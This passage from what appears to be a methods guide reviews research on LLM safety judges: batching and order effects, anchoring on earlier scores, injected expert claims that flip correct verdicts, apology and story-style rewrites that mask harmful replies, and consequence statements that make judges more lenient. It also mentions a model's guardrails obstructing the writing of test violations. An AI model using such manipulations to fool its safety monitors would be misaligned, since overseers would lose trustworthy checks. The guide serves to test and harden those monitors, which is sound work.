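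In the four reviews where fewer than 20% of the papers were relevant, Llama included more papers when it judged them in batches. In the review where only 2.9% were relevant, the share it included rose by 7.8 percentage points. A similar rise in the running example would more than double the reported unsafe rate. In the only review where about half the papers were relevant, the share fell by 25 points. However, GPT-5-mini's overall share hardly changed in three of the four reviews with few relevant papers, so the effect may be specific to Llama. Stating the true share of relevant papers in the prompt didn't help, and changed none of Llama's 6,642 batched decisions.

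A summary score can mislead. In one of these reviews, batching raised Llama's F2, a measure that penalizes missed papers more than false alarms, from 0.37 to 0.46, but it corrected only 29 decisions and made 85 worse.

### How one verdict affects the next

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, studied how a model's previous verdict affects its next one. They gave three commercial models the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches, and each model accepted or rejected the proposals in turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency. People who judge a series of cases avoid streaks in a similar way.

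Part of this gap may be an artifact. Each proposal appears once per batch, so after the judge accepts a good one, the remaining proposals are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this can account for at most 3.4 percentage points. The measured gap is 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 8.9, so the previous verdict seems to affect the next one.

The usual remedy is to shuffle the items many times and average each item's verdicts. Li and Ding show that, under their statistical model, this reliably finds the best item in a set if it is far enough ahead of the second best. Comparing two groups of items is harder. In the model, each item has a fixed score θ, and the context adds a shift *C*, which depends on the previous verdict, on whether the item comes first and on how strict the judge is in that batch. The probability of a positive verdict is:

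1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + *C*)))

Shuffling exposes both groups to the same mix of shifts. But because the formula gives an S-shaped curve, a shift changes the probability a lot for a borderline item and hardly at all for a clear one.

Suppose a developer compares two chatbots, and a positive verdict flags a reply as unsafe. Every reply from the first chatbot has a θ of −2, so the judge flags 12% of them. Half of the second chatbot's replies are clearly safe, with a θ of −4, and half are borderline, with a θ of 0. Its average θ is also −2, but the judge flags 26% of its replies. Now suppose the batches make the judge more lenient and lower every θ by 0.5. The rates fall to 8% and 19%, and the gap between the chatbots shrinks from 14 points to 12, although neither chatbot has changed.

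Li and Ding simulated two groups with the same average θ but different spreads, and tested for a difference at the 5% level. With simple averaging, the test found a false difference in 18% of the simulations with 30 batches and in 55% of those with 150. The error rate rose because extra batches reduced the noise but not the bias. When they fitted the full model and compared the groups' average θ, a standard test found a false difference in only about 4–6% of cases.

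Whether simple averaging is wrong depends on what the developer wants to know. Li and Ding define quality as the average θ. A developer who reports the share of unsafe replies wants the average probability instead, and by that measure the second chatbot is worse even if the judge sees every reply alone. This developer still has the problem that batching can change the gap between the chatbots. Fitting the full model is also awkward when most replies get the same verdict in every batch, as they probably would in safety coding, because θ then has no finite estimate for those replies.

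The same dependence can arise without batching if a program judges items one after another in a single conversation. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave 12 models a yes-or-no question either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. When the verdict was the most common answer over ten runs, the history changed 15% of verdicts overall and 11% in content moderation. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the models ran at a temperature of 1.

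Five earlier answers had about the same average effect as fifty, so starting a new conversation every fifty items wouldn't solve the problem. The direction of the effect is less clear. Temkit describes a drift toward "no", but the paper's formula for the bias and the probabilities it reports for two of the models imply a drift toward "yes". This discrepancy doesn't affect the flip rates.

### Earlier scores and claims left in the prompt

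Even in a new call, the judge may see an earlier verdict on an item. A program might show a second judge the first judge's label, or a file from a moderation tool might include a risk score. In psychology, anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether LLM judges are influenced by earlier scores. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring rules. Another also said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score" drawn at random from below the pass mark. Across 192,000 calls, seven of the eight models gave lower average scores with the extra information. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude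 Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 for GPT-4.1.

Whether the judge sees an earlier score may matter more than what that score is. On one text, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without the extra information, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned only a revision, and 4.36 when it also gave an attempt number and a score. Whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made little difference. The design can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number, but a developer has no reason to show the judge either one.

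The same team also tested category labels, using 441 messages from a company's compliance system that humans had sorted into three classes. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these errors when it didn't see the classifier's label, but only 11% when it did. For the 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers put a false label in the prompt, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. A developer who uses a second judge to check the first should therefore hide the first judge's verdict from the second.

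Removing the earlier verdict is more dependable than telling the judge to ignore it. When warned to ignore it, GPT-4.1 was 74% accurate on the compliance messages whether or not it saw the false label. But when it scored a summary, the extra information lowered the summary's score by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63.

Written claims can have a similar effect, even on judges that can check the facts. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers added a sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. The added sentence overturned up to 40% of the judge's otherwise correct verdicts, depending on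 the judge and the set of tasks.

Looking harder at the evidence wouldn't necessarily have helped. Brown and colleagues had other models compare the judges' work with and without the claim. In 67–75% of the harmful flips by two Claude judges, the judge investigated as it had without the claim, reached the right conclusion, and then changed its verdict to match the claim. A remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work still flipped about one in ten correct verdicts. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as little effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

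A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced harmful flips by one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the claim corrected from 30% to 12%. In safety coding, developers can easily avoid this loss of corrections by keeping any existing expert assessment of a reply out of the prompt and combining it with the judge's verdict afterwards.

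Deleting an earlier score from the judge's prompt may not remove its influence. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a system for detecting illicit Bitcoin transactions, in which one model gathers evidence and another judges it. The judge followed risk scores that the researchers had inserted. Hiding the score from the judge didn't solve the problem, because the first model had seen it and the evidence that model gathered still reflected it. A safety pipeline would face the same risk if a model summarized long conversations for the judge after seeing a classifier's scores.

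### What batching saves

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) make a strong case for batching in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*. They took 3,962 tweets about content moderation that trained coders had already labeled and had eight models label them in batches of 1 to 1,000. With batches of 100, token costs fell by more than 80%, and six of the eight models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. They estimate that batching 25 tweets and asking four questions at once would cut the cost of labeling 100,000 tweets from about $337 to under $50. But with batches of 250 or more, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27–36 points, partly because many of their answers were unreadable.

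These findings are compatible with those of Xie and Alanwar, who also found little change in aggregate accuracy. But Pipal and colleagues used a single shuffled order throughout, so they couldn't measure how many labels would change if the items were batched differently. Their advice to use batches of 25 to 100 is reasonable for a study that needs only overall accuracy on fairly common categories. In safety coding, a 2-point drop in accuracy means 20 more errors among the 1,000 replies. If all of them were false alarms, the reported unsafe rate would rise from 5% to 7%.

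Developers can also get most of the savings without batching by using prompt caching, in which the provider stores the part of the prompt that every call shares and charges less for reusing it. According to Xie and Alanwar, cached tokens cost at most a tenth of the normal price for Anthropic's models and for OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 on.

Let *S* be the number of tokens in the codebook and instructions, *L* the number in one item, *k* the number of items per batch, and *c* the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. The table shows the results of the researchers' cost formulas for *S* = 2,000, *k* = 25 and *c* = 0.1. It excludes the cost of the judge's answers and the one-time cost of storing the codebook.

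| Setup | Input cost per item | Short reply (300 tokens) | Long conversation (3,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, no cache | *S* + *L* | 2,300 | 5,000 |
| One item, cached codebook | *cS* + *L* | 500 | 3,200 |
| 25 items, no cache | *S*/*k* + *L* | 380 | 3,080 |
| 25 items, cached codebook | *cS*/*k* + *L* | 308 | 3,008 |

For short replies, caching the codebook alone saves about 94% as much as batching without a cache. For long conversations, the codebook is a small part of the prompt, so batching saves at most another 6% once the codebook is cached.

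Caching works only if all the shared text, including the instruction on how to answer, comes before the item. That text must also meet a minimum length of 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, so a 2,000-token codebook would be too short to cache with some models.

### Single items or measured batches

Judging one item per call with a cached codebook is the better default for safety coding. For the 1,000 short replies, it uses the equivalent of 120,000 more input tokens than batching without a cache. At the $1 per million input tokens that Pipal and colleagues list for Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference is 12 cents.

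Batching can still make sense for millions of short, mostly unambiguous items if the developer measures how much it changes the verdicts. The developer can run the judge on a sample of items one at a time, then in batches divided randomly in two different ways, and count how many verdicts differ. Repeating one division with the items relabeled shows how many verdicts flip after a trivial change. None of these checks requires human labels. The developer should also report how much the list of flagged items changes, because when most replies are safe, the overall flip rate will be low even if the judge flags quite different replies each time.

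Items should be shown in random order, since the files they come from may be sorted. When Xie and Alanwar grouped the Chinese comments by topic instead of leaving them in file order, 7–9% of the verdicts changed. Smaller batches don't help much. On the harm and grading tasks, judging items in batches of five instead of one at a time changed 9–16% of the verdicts, compared with 12–23% for batches of fifty.

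A possible compromise is to judge doubtful items one at a time and the rest in batches, but the judge's confidence is a poor guide to which items are doubtful. Even when a model was sure of its single-item verdicts, 6–21% of its verdicts on those items flipped between batches. Better candidates are items whose verdicts differ when the whole set is randomly divided into batches twice. This check also misses many unstable items, since a reply with a *p* of 0.9 gets the same verdict both times in 82% of cases.

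## Testing the judge for systematic errors

A developer can look for a judge's systematic errors by changing something about a reply that has no bearing on its safety and checking whether the verdict changes. For example, the developer could add a polite closing line to a reply that describes a method of self-harm, then run the judge on both versions. If the judge flags the original and passes the polite version, it is responding to politeness and will probably make the same mistake with other polite replies. Rerunning the judge on unchanged replies doesn't reveal systematic errors like this one.

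A developer can test the judge by making irrelevant edits to replies and checking whether its verdicts change. This doesn't require human labels, although someone has to confirm that the edits really are irrelevant. Some verdicts change even when the reply doesn't, so the developer should also rerun the judge on the unedited replies and subtract the rate at which those verdicts change. A judge that labels everything safe would also pass, because its verdict never changes. The developer therefore also needs edits that should change the verdict, such as adding a method of self-harm to a safe reply.

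### Apologies, position and length

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, ran this kind of test on 11 judges from five model families. They used 2,303 pairs of chatbot replies to prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexual content and child sexual abuse material. For each pair, the judges chose the safer reply or declared a tie.

In the tie test, the judge compared a reply with an altered copy. The alteration did not affect safety, so the right answer was always a tie. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the judge called the altered copy safer, minus the percentage in which it called the original safer. In the win-rate test, the replies came from two different chatbots, as in a real comparison. The researchers altered all of one chatbot's replies and measured how many points its win rate moved.

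The table gives the lowest and highest results among the 11 judges. A positive figure means the judge favored the altered reply or, for position, the reply shown first.

| Feature | Alteration | Tie test | Win-rate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | Opens with an apology and a refusal, then gives the original reply | −49 to 97 | −8 to 15 |
| Position | Swaps the order of the two replies | −36 to 64 | −29 to 18 |
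| Authority | Adds a fake source | −48 to 2 | −8 to 0 |
| Length | Says the same thing in more words | −25 to 8 | −2 to 0 |
| Closing offer | Ends by offering further help | −17 to 10 | −1 to 2 |

An apology swayed GPT-4 Turbo almost completely in the tie test (a score of 97) but moved win rates by only 15 points. The same modest bias could produce both results. Suppose an apology adds 0.4 to how safe a reply seems to the judge, and the difference between two chatbots' replies follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. When the replies are otherwise identical, the apology decides every pair. When they differ, it decides only the close ones, and the win rate of two evenly matched chatbots goes from 50% to about 66%. The tie test is therefore good at detecting a bias, but the win-rate test better shows how much that bias distorts comparisons between chatbots. A 15-point shift is still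 large, since rerunning unchanged pairs moved win rates by at most 0.6 points.

The order of the two replies had the largest effect on win rates. Claude 3 Haiku favored the second reply by 29 points, while Llama 3 70B favored the first by 18. This is a serious problem when a judge compares two chatbots' replies side by side. It doesn't arise when the judge codes each of the 1,000 replies about self-harm in a separate call, though order within a batch can have similar effects.

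Length alone had little effect on the judges' verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model reword each reply at greater length without changing its meaning, and no win rate moved by more than about 2 points. Earlier studies had found that judges favor longer replies, but the longer replies in those studies often contained more information.

The 11 judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current models, but the findings on length and position seem to still hold. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models on general tasks and found almost no length bias in any of them. It also found that judges with very repeatable verdicts often had a severe position bias.

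The closest newer evidence on apologies comes from a 2026 paper. *Style Over Substance* added wording that made harmful replies sound safe or refusals sound dangerous, without changing the content. Seven of the eight judges changed some verdicts, and the eighth, a specialized safeguard model, changed none. Human annotators checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed that 90 were errors by the judge. However, about half of the 100 came from a judge that only searches for keywords.

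Keyword searches can build the apology bias into a pipeline. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses two methods to count refusals, and one of them counts any reply containing "I'm sorry". A reply that begins "I'm sorry you're going through this" and then describes a method of self-harm would count as a refusal.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that apologies have become less common in refusals by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A judge that rewards apologies could therefore skew comparisons between older and newer models in favor of the older ones.

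Checking the judge against human labels won't necessarily expose a bias toward irrelevant features such as apologies. If 80% of the safe replies in the labeled set contain an apology, a judge can get most labels right just by looking for apologies. It will do much worse on a chatbot that doesn't apologize. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, larger models agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they weren't consistently less sensitive to irrelevant features.

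### Style

Safety coding usually requires judging a single reply rather than comparing replies. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open models trained to do this. They had another model rewrite 100 labeled replies, half of them unsafe, each in three styles: as bullet points, as news and as a story. New human labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels almost perfectly.

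The judge released with HarmBench, a safety benchmark, missed 6 of the 50 unsafe replies in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 to 35 and WildGuard's from 1 to 6. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer, but its false alarms rose from six to nine. Rewriting the replies as bullet points made little difference to any of the judges. With so few replies, the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

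The HarmBench judge also raised fewer false alarms about stories, so it flagged 39% of them, compared with 55% of the original replies. A developer whose new chatbot wrote in a more literary style could therefore report a large safety improvement that had not happened.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran a similar test on newer, general-purpose judges. They had a model rewrite each piece of advice in ten ways, for example in a more formal tone or with the conclusion first. Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts on the versions matched 85% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's matched 78% of the time. The other four judges' verdicts matched more than 97% of the time, but those judges labeled nearly everything safe, so their verdicts would rarely differ anyway. Some of the rewrites also made the advice more confident or more hedged, which may be relevant to safety because overconfident financial advice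 can be harmful.

Text that someone has written deliberately to fool a judge can cause far larger errors than accidental differences in style.

### Rewording the codebook

A developer can run the same kind of test on the judge's instructions. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges records of AI agents at work and a safety policy, which served as the codebook. They kept the records fixed and rewrote the policy by restructuring its sentences, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the meaning, including the policy's scope, its exceptions and how much risk it allowed. The researchers then calculated:

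excess flip rate = flip rate after a rewrite − flip rate on identical reruns

About 8% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts flipped after a rewrite, but 6.8% flipped when the researchers ran the same prompt again, so its excess flip rate was only 1.1%. The excess was 3.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, counting only readable answers. Moving the exceptions had the most effect on DeepSeek, at 9.1%. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips.

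The judges responded much more strongly to a real policy change than to meaningless rewrites, so the abstract's claim of "comparable strength" is an overstatement. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32–71% of verdicts flipped, and all but one of those flips went from unsafe to safe. Even for Gemini, this change had more than four times the effect of the rewrites.

The paper also classifies 18–43% of the flips as unreasonable, because they occurred on clear cases after rewrites that preserved the meaning. But these percentages include flips that a rerun would have produced anyway. The share was 31% even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no excess flips.

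A flip in the verdict also doesn't show which verdict was wrong. In one case, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but the judge marked the agent's response unsafe on all three runs. After the researchers moved the policy's exceptions to the front, the judge correctly marked the response safe, even though the exceptions had nothing to do with the case.

Irrelevant details in the instructions can also change the judge's verdicts. Adding version numbers and notes from a review committee to the policy flipped 2.5–10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Developers who keep such notes in their codebook should remove them before pasting the codebook into the prompt.

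### Choosing a scale

Some developers ask the judge for a rating and count every reply above a cutoff as unsafe. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested how much the scale and the prompt affect such ratings. They had ten recent models rate 521 sentences for toxicity, using four scales and three levels of prompt detail. They then converted all ratings to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared them with the average ratings of 15 people.

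The average judge's mean rating was only 0.16 points from the human mean, compared with 0.82 and 1.03 points for two widely used toxicity classifiers. But for some judges, changing the scale alone moved the mean rating by as much as 0.93 points.

Most of the difference in ratings between scales came from one that ran from −3 to 3, on which the judges rated sentences as too toxic. The researchers suggest that the judges seemed to treat zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. A judge that gives a harmless sentence 0 instead of −3 has in effect rated it 4 out of 7. Without this scale, switching scales moved the mean rating by only 0.07 points on average. More detailed prompts also reduced the problem, probably because they explained what each number meant. Developers who use ratings should therefore choose a scale that starts at zero or one and define its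 points.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

A judge's prompt might mention the purpose of the evaluation, such as deciding whether to release a model. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by adding one of three statements to the prompt: that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained, that low scores would lead to it being shut down, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

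Three judges rated replies to HarmBench prompts that the researchers had designed to be borderline. All three flagged fewer of these replies after every statement. The largest drop was for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of the replies without a statement and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release. The researchers had expected this statement to make judges stricter. They searched the judge's written reasoning for words related to the consequences and found none, so a developer reading it would probably not have noticed the effect.

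The effect was much less consistent on another set of borderline replies, to WildGuard prompts. The same DeepSeek judge flagged slightly more of them when the judge prompt mentioned release, and Qwen2.5-72B didn't flag fewer after any of the statements. Each judge scored each reply only once per statement, so there is no rerun baseline to subtract. Because the replies were deliberately ambiguous, flagging fewer of them isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, a judge can apply a codebook without being told the consequences, so it makes sense to leave them out of its prompt.

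### Harm categories and languages

A judge that works well for one kind of harm may not work well for another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared six judges' verdicts on advice in regulated fields, such as finance, with their verdicts on replies to prompts about violence and other overt harms. In English, the judges agreed no better than chance on whether advice was safe (alpha = −0.04), but they agreed more on whether replies about overt harms were safe (alpha = 0.60).

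Overt harm may look easier to judge than it is, because most of the replies in that category were refusals or standard disclaimers. A judge can recognize a refusal without deciding how dangerous the content is. The category also had only 56 English replies. None had human labels, so the judges may have agreed on some wrong verdicts.

Self-harm was among the harder categories for the 11 judges Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested. None agreed with the majority of human annotators more than 60% of the time about which of two replies was safer. For child sexual abuse material, the best judge reached 78%. Part of the disagreement may be because the annotators had detailed training and a rubric that the judges didn't get.

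Judges may also be worse at noticing what a reply leaves out. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found that it was better at spotting appropriate content than omissions. It often failed to object when a reply gave a predicted credit score, for example, without any disclaimer. A reply about self-harm could similarly be unsafe if it omits a crisis number. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges about specific content instead of asking for an overall judgment of safety. A judge is less likely to overlook the question "Does the reply give a crisis number?" than an item in a long list of requirements.

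The same judge sometimes rated the same content differently across languages. It marked one reply unsafe in Hindi for lacking warnings, but marked the English original safe even though that version lacked them too. For overt harm, the alpha between judges was 0.61 in French but 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. Raw agreement was about 90% in all three languages, so a small number of disagreements may account for the gap. Some of the differences may also be due to poor translations by Google Translate.

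*AfriGuard* (2026) reports that human reviewers agreed with more than 87% of a judge's labels in African languages. This is encouraging, but the figure is raw agreement, not corrected for chance. The reviewers also seem to have assessed labels that the judge had already assigned, so automation bias may have raised the figure. A developer whose chatbot serves users in several languages should run the tests in each language.

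### Leniency and disagreement about empathy

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) studied the commercial models GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges of psychological safety. The paper calls them frontier judges, though the GPT and Gemini models are smaller, cheaper versions. Models from the same three families had written 3,000 messages to simulated users seeking emotional support, company or coaching. Each judge rated every message from 0 to 5 on six qualities and marked whether the user was in crisis.

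Agreement between the judges (alpha) was 0.80 on whether there was a crisis but only 0.24 on empathy. The codebook defines empathy as understanding the user rather than sounding warm, and it caps the score for performative warmth at 3. In the cases where the judges and a psychologist disagreed most, the judges gave warm but hollow messages a 4 or 5, while the psychologist gave them a 1 or 2. The researchers think this is because companies train models to produce the same warmth that the judges are supposed to mark down. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

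Agreement was low on whether the chatbot gave safe advice (alpha = 0.47) and kept appropriate boundaries (0.41), but higher on how well it handled a crisis (0.77). The paper's claim that disagreement is concentrated in the ratings that matter most for safety is therefore only partly true.

The Gemini judge was the most lenient. Its average overall score was 4.56, compared with 4.05 for GPT and 3.67 for Claude. The judges differed much more in how many messages they failed. A message fails on crisis handling if it scores below 2.5, and Gemini failed 9.7% of the messages to users in crisis, compared with 26.7% for GPT and 30.8% for Claude. In one conversation, the user was holding blades, and the chatbot responded warmly but didn't give any crisis resources or involve the parent who was there. Gemini gave the response 5 out of 5 for crisis handling.

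Qwen3-14B, an open model, was even more lenient, catching only 1.8% of the failures identified by averaging the three commercial judges' scores.

### Does a judge favor its own family?

The paper also reports that the Gemini judge scored its own family's messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, with an average of 4.14 compared with 3.16. But this comparison doesn't account for Gemini's leniency toward all messages. The published averages can be used to calculate how each judge's scores for the other families' messages differed from the other judges' scores.

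| Judge | Difference on its own family's messages | Difference on other families' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.99 | +0.56 |
| GPT | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Claude | −0.12 | −0.89 |

Gemini favors its own family's messages by about 0.43 points after its general leniency is subtracted. The same calculation gives 0.77 for Claude, although the paper describes Claude as slightly self-critical. Claude was much harsher than the other judges on other families' messages but hardly harsher on its own family's.

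Even these adjusted figures don't establish favoritism. Scores can't exceed 5, so judges have much less room to disagree about good messages than about weak ones. The GPT and Claude judges gave Gemini's messages by far the lowest scores, so a lenient judge would differ from them most on those messages, whoever wrote them. The Gemini judge also scored its own family's messages lower than the others, at 4.14 compared with about 4.77. A better test would compare judges' scores for messages from different families that people had rated as equally good.

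The human ratings in this study are too limited to establish whether the judges make systematic errors. They come from one psychologist, who helped design the scoring system and rated only 173 messages that all three judges had also scored. Gemini scored crisis handling 1.89 points higher than the psychologist did, but only about 11 messages were scored for it.

The same caution applies to the results on detecting crises. The psychologist identified about 12 crises, and each judge missed two or three of them. The paper describes the judges as erring in the safe direction because their false alarms outnumbered the crises they missed, but a system that misses about a fifth of crises isn't erring safely. With so few crises in the sample, the true share could be much higher or lower.

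The researchers also have an interest in the result, because the paper introduces their own free judge. They trained it on a blend of the three judges' scores, with weights based partly on the psychologist's ratings. They acknowledge that its advantage over the commercial judges follows from how they built this target, and that they still need to validate it with more raters. But the disagreement between the commercial judges, which is the most useful part of the study, doesn't depend on the psychologist's ratings.

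### Building a test set

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from RAND that automates much of this testing. A model edits sample replies, a person can accept, change or reject each edited version, and the judge then scores them. Some edits change only the layout, wording or length, while others are meant to reverse the verdict.

In a trial with four judges, none was reliable on every test. Layout changes such as extra blank lines caused more errors than paraphrasing on two of the three benchmarks where the researchers tried both. But most tests used only ten replies, so a single reply could move a score by 10 points. The tool also compares each verdict with the expected label instead of with the judge's verdict on the original reply, so a low score on the layout test may include mistakes the judge had already made on the original replies.

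A developer could build a similar test set for the 1,000 replies about self-harm. It might contain 100 replies, half of which the judge flagged, and include many borderline cases. The table lists some possible edits.

| Edit | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|
| Add blank lines or turn paragraphs into bullet points | Stay the same |
| Say the same thing in more words | Stay the same |
| Retell the reply as a story | Stay the same |
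| Translate the message and reply into another language | Stay the same |
| Add a description of a method to a safe reply | Change to unsafe |
| Delete a crisis number that the codebook requires | Change to unsafe |
| Remove the only unsafe sentence from a reply | Change to safe |

Someone who knows the codebook should check every edited reply without seeing the judge's verdicts, because an edit that is irrelevant to one kind of harm may matter for another. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant could treat an added refusal as irrelevant because the harmful text was still there. But an otherwise good reply to someone who is thinking about suicide could become unsafe if it opens by refusing to discuss it.

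People may also have to write some of the unsafe versions themselves. Dev and colleagues used GPT-4o to insert violations into 16 records of AI agents at work, and a person had to correct 14 of them, mainly because of the model's safety guardrails.

The number of replies matters because even a serious bias may affect only a few verdicts. If an edit flips 5% of verdicts, a test with ten replies has a 60% chance of finding no flips at all. With 100 replies, the chance is less than 1%.

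The developer should run the judge twice on the original replies and once on the edited versions, then count the verdicts that change in each direction. Suppose retelling the replies as stories changes eight verdicts from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the judge is probably more lenient toward stories. Four changes in one direction and five in the other would suggest ordinary inconsistency, especially if rerunning the judge on the original replies changes about as many verdicts.

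These results apply only to the codebook the developer used. When Weng and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest excess flip rate of the four smaller judges to the highest. The developer should therefore repeat the test after any substantial change to the codebook, even if the judge stays the same.

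## Choosing temperature, seed and model version

Weng and colleagues found that a judge can change its verdict on a reply even when the prompt, including the codebook, stays the same. Developers usually try to prevent this by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed and model version. These settings make such changes less frequent but rarely eliminate them, and a consistent verdict can still be wrong.

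### How temperature and the seed work

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token it could write next. The program converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If *z*_i is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is:

p_i = e^(*z*_i / *T*) / (sum of e^(*z*_j / *T*) over all tokens *j*)

Suppose a judge is about to write its verdict, and SAFE scores 2.2 points higher than UNSAFE. At a temperature of 1, it writes SAFE 90% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 99%, and raising it to 2 lowers it to 75%. A temperature of zero would mean dividing the scores by zero, so the program instead takes the token with the highest score, and the verdict should always be SAFE.

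The seed is the starting point for the program's random number generator, so the same seed produces the same sequence of random draws. At temperature zero there are no random draws, so the seed should make no difference. At higher temperatures, it controls only the draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this randomness from variation in the arithmetic and in the servers, which a seed doesn't affect.

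### Why temperature zero need not repeat

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates the rounding with numbers limited to three significant digits. Adding 23.4 to 1,230 gives 1,250 because the last two digits of 1,253.4 don't fit.

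With the same three-digit arithmetic, suppose UNSAFE has a score of 0.2 and the score of SAFE is the sum of 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −100. The exact sum is 0.8, but the computer's result depends on the order in which it adds the numbers.

| Order | Steps, with rounding | Score of SAFE | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number after another | 100 + 0.4 = 100, then 100 + 0.4 = 100, then 100 − 100 = 0 | 0 | UNSAFE |
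| In pairs | 100 + 0.4 = 100 and 0.4 − 100 = −99.6, then 100 − 99.6 = 0.4 | 0.4 | SAFE |

The example greatly exaggerates the rounding. In a real model the differences are usually tiny, so they change the next token only when two tokens are almost tied.

The order of the additions can change because servers process many users' requests together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a chip with two processors. When the chip handles one request, it splits the sum between the processors, which add the numbers in pairs. When it handles four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds each one's numbers in sequence. A verdict can therefore depend on how busy the server is, which the developer can't see or control. This differs from putting several replies into one prompt, because the other users' texts never enter the judge's prompt.

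Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got results identical to the last digit. The results changed when the number of rows processed together changed. Many engineers have blamed differences between runs on the chip's simultaneous calculations finishing in a different order, an explanation the lab found incomplete. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that some software libraries do use operations whose result depends on which calculation finishes first, so that explanation may still apply in places.

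Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". After the company replaced the parts of the software that depended on how many requests the server was handling, all 1,000 answers were identical.

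Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Similarly, a judge can word its reasoning in 80 ways and still reach the same verdict. But a judge that writes a long explanation encounters many more near ties between possible next words than one that answers in a single word, and any of them could change the rest of the explanation.

Answers can vary even when requests are sent one at a time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that prompt caching could change the answers to requests that ran alone, because it changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass. A developer who caches the codebook can check whether this affects the verdicts by judging a sample of replies with and without the cache. The same paper cites earlier research in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

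### What exact repetition costs

The fix slows the model. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running open models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

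The slowdown can be much greater on busy servers. Zhao and colleagues found that fixes of this kind cut the work a server could do by up to 74%. Their own method keeps the standard calculations but always runs them on groups of the same size, filling empty places with dummy requests. It handled 15–324% more work than the earlier fixes. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs exact repetition can also slow down every request in its group, by 56% in one test. The paper suggests this may be why few commercial services offer exact repetition.

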